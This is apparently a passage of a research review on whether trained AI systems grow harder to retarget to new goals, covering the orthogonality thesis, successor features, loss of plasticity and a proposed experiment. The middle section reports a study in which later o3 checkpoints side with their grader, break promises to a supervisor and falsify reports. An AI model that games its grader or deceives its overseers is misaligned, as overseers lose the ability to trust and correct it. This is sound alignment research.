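### What a rising cost would imply about goals and capability

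The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis does not cover which combinations training is likely to produce.

Some people also treat goals and capability as separable in practice, like a chess program's formula for judging positions and its search procedure. If they were separable, replacing a system's goal should take about the same effort however long the system had trained. If the effort instead rises with training, that would suggest that the goal and the knowledge are entangled in the weights.

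The successor features that Chua and colleagues used are an example of deliberate separation. They split an action's value into predictions about the world, $\psi$, and reward weights, $w$:

$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w.$$

Suppose going left leads to the green box and going right to the yellow one, with predictions of $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$ respectively. With reward weights of $(1, -1)$, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth −0.8. If the weights change to $(-1, 1)$, the values become −0.9 and 0.8, and the agent goes right without learning anything new about the world.

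The separation is incomplete even here. In the standard version, $\psi$ predicts what will happen if the agent keeps its current policy. If that policy always leads to the green box, the predictions may contain almost nothing about how to reach the yellow one. The agent could then assign a low value to its old behavior without being able to identify a better one. Wan and colleagues' two-step agent had a similar problem.

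A network can become harder to train toward a new goal for reasons unrelated to goals. One with many dead units, for example, could be just as slow to learn a new fact or a new language. The increase in difficulty would be evidence of entanglement only if it were larger for new goals than for equally demanding new skills.

Because of transfer, retargeting a system may also take much less total training than starting with a new one, as it did for the network trained with continual backpropagation on Continual ImageNet. If so, much of the system's knowledge would be useful for both goals, as separability would predict, even if the system had become harder to retarget than its earlier checkpoints.

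Remedies weaken the argument further. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes copying an agent's policy from a trained network into a newly initialized, partly frozen one before the agent learns from new experience. If the copy behaves the same way but learns faster, the obstacle was the old weights rather than the behavior they produced. The copying still counts toward the cost of retargeting. Scale may also help, since the multilingual scaling law predicts that larger models lose plasticity later, although developers also train them on more data.

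The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of capability can be combined with almost any goal. This could be true even if a trained system could not be retargeted with reasonable effort, because a developer might be able to train another equally capable system toward the new goal from the start. If retargeting becomes harder, that would count against the more practical assumption that developers can build a capable system first and easily correct its goal later.

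### Models that follow the grader

A model's behavior can change without its goal changing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave according to what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and the model's developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

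$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{developer prefers } f).$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this measure to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

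Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

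The pattern also appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the trend in coding style was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. It also reports that the trend was not explained by later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents. But all the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run.

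Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns the same reward as one with the intended goal. Training against bad behavior might then change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers did not measure how much retraining it takes to change what a model pursues.

The late checkpoint kept its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so in a sense its behavior was easier to change than the early checkpoint's. But if its goal was still to get the grader's approval, that goal had not changed. A retargeting cost based only on graded behavior could therefore fall during training while the underlying goal became harder to change, making retargeting look easier than it is.

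### An experiment that would measure the cost

A direct test would save checkpoints after different amounts of reinforcement learning on one reward. Copies of each checkpoint would then train on a new reward in the same environment, and the researchers would count the updates needed to reach a set score. They would also need to do the following:

- **Vary the new reward.** It should sometimes agree with the old one, sometimes be unrelated and sometimes oppose it. Some versions should lead toward pretrained behavior and others away from it, because of elasticity.
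- **Keep the training comparable.** The learning rate during the original run should stay constant, so that later checkpoints do not differ just because it has fallen. For retraining, the researchers should tune it separately for each checkpoint.
- **Teach the new objective in two ways.** If a late checkpoint learns slowly from rewards but quickly from examples, the main problem is probably exploration.
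- **Include runs that fail.** Balloch counted the steps an agent needed to master a changed environment, but only for runs that succeeded both before and after the change. Leaving out failures could hide the most severe cases.
- **Measure general plasticity.** The random-offset probe that Bordne and Biedenkapp used would give no checkpoint a head start. Its offsets are $\sin(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, so the average squared error always starts at ½ per output. A language model would also need a more natural comparison, such as learning new facts or an unfamiliar skill under the old objective.

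The researchers could then compare the slowdown on the new goal with the slowdown on the comparison task:

$$\text{goal-specific slowdown} = \frac{N_{\text{goal}}(\text{late})\,/\,N_{\text{goal}}(\text{early})}{N_{\text{skill}}(\text{late})\,/\,N_{\text{skill}}(\text{early})},$$

where $N$ is the number of updates needed. Suppose the new goal takes 1,000 updates from the early checkpoint and 3,000 from the late one, while the new skill takes 1,000 and 1,500. The slowdown is threefold for the goal and 1.5-fold for the skill, so the goal-specific part is a factor of 2. A value near 1 would point to a general loss of plasticity.

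After retraining, the researchers should repeat the test with contrasting beliefs. If the model still pursues the new objective when it believes the grader rewards something else, the training has probably changed more than the model's guess about what earns reward.
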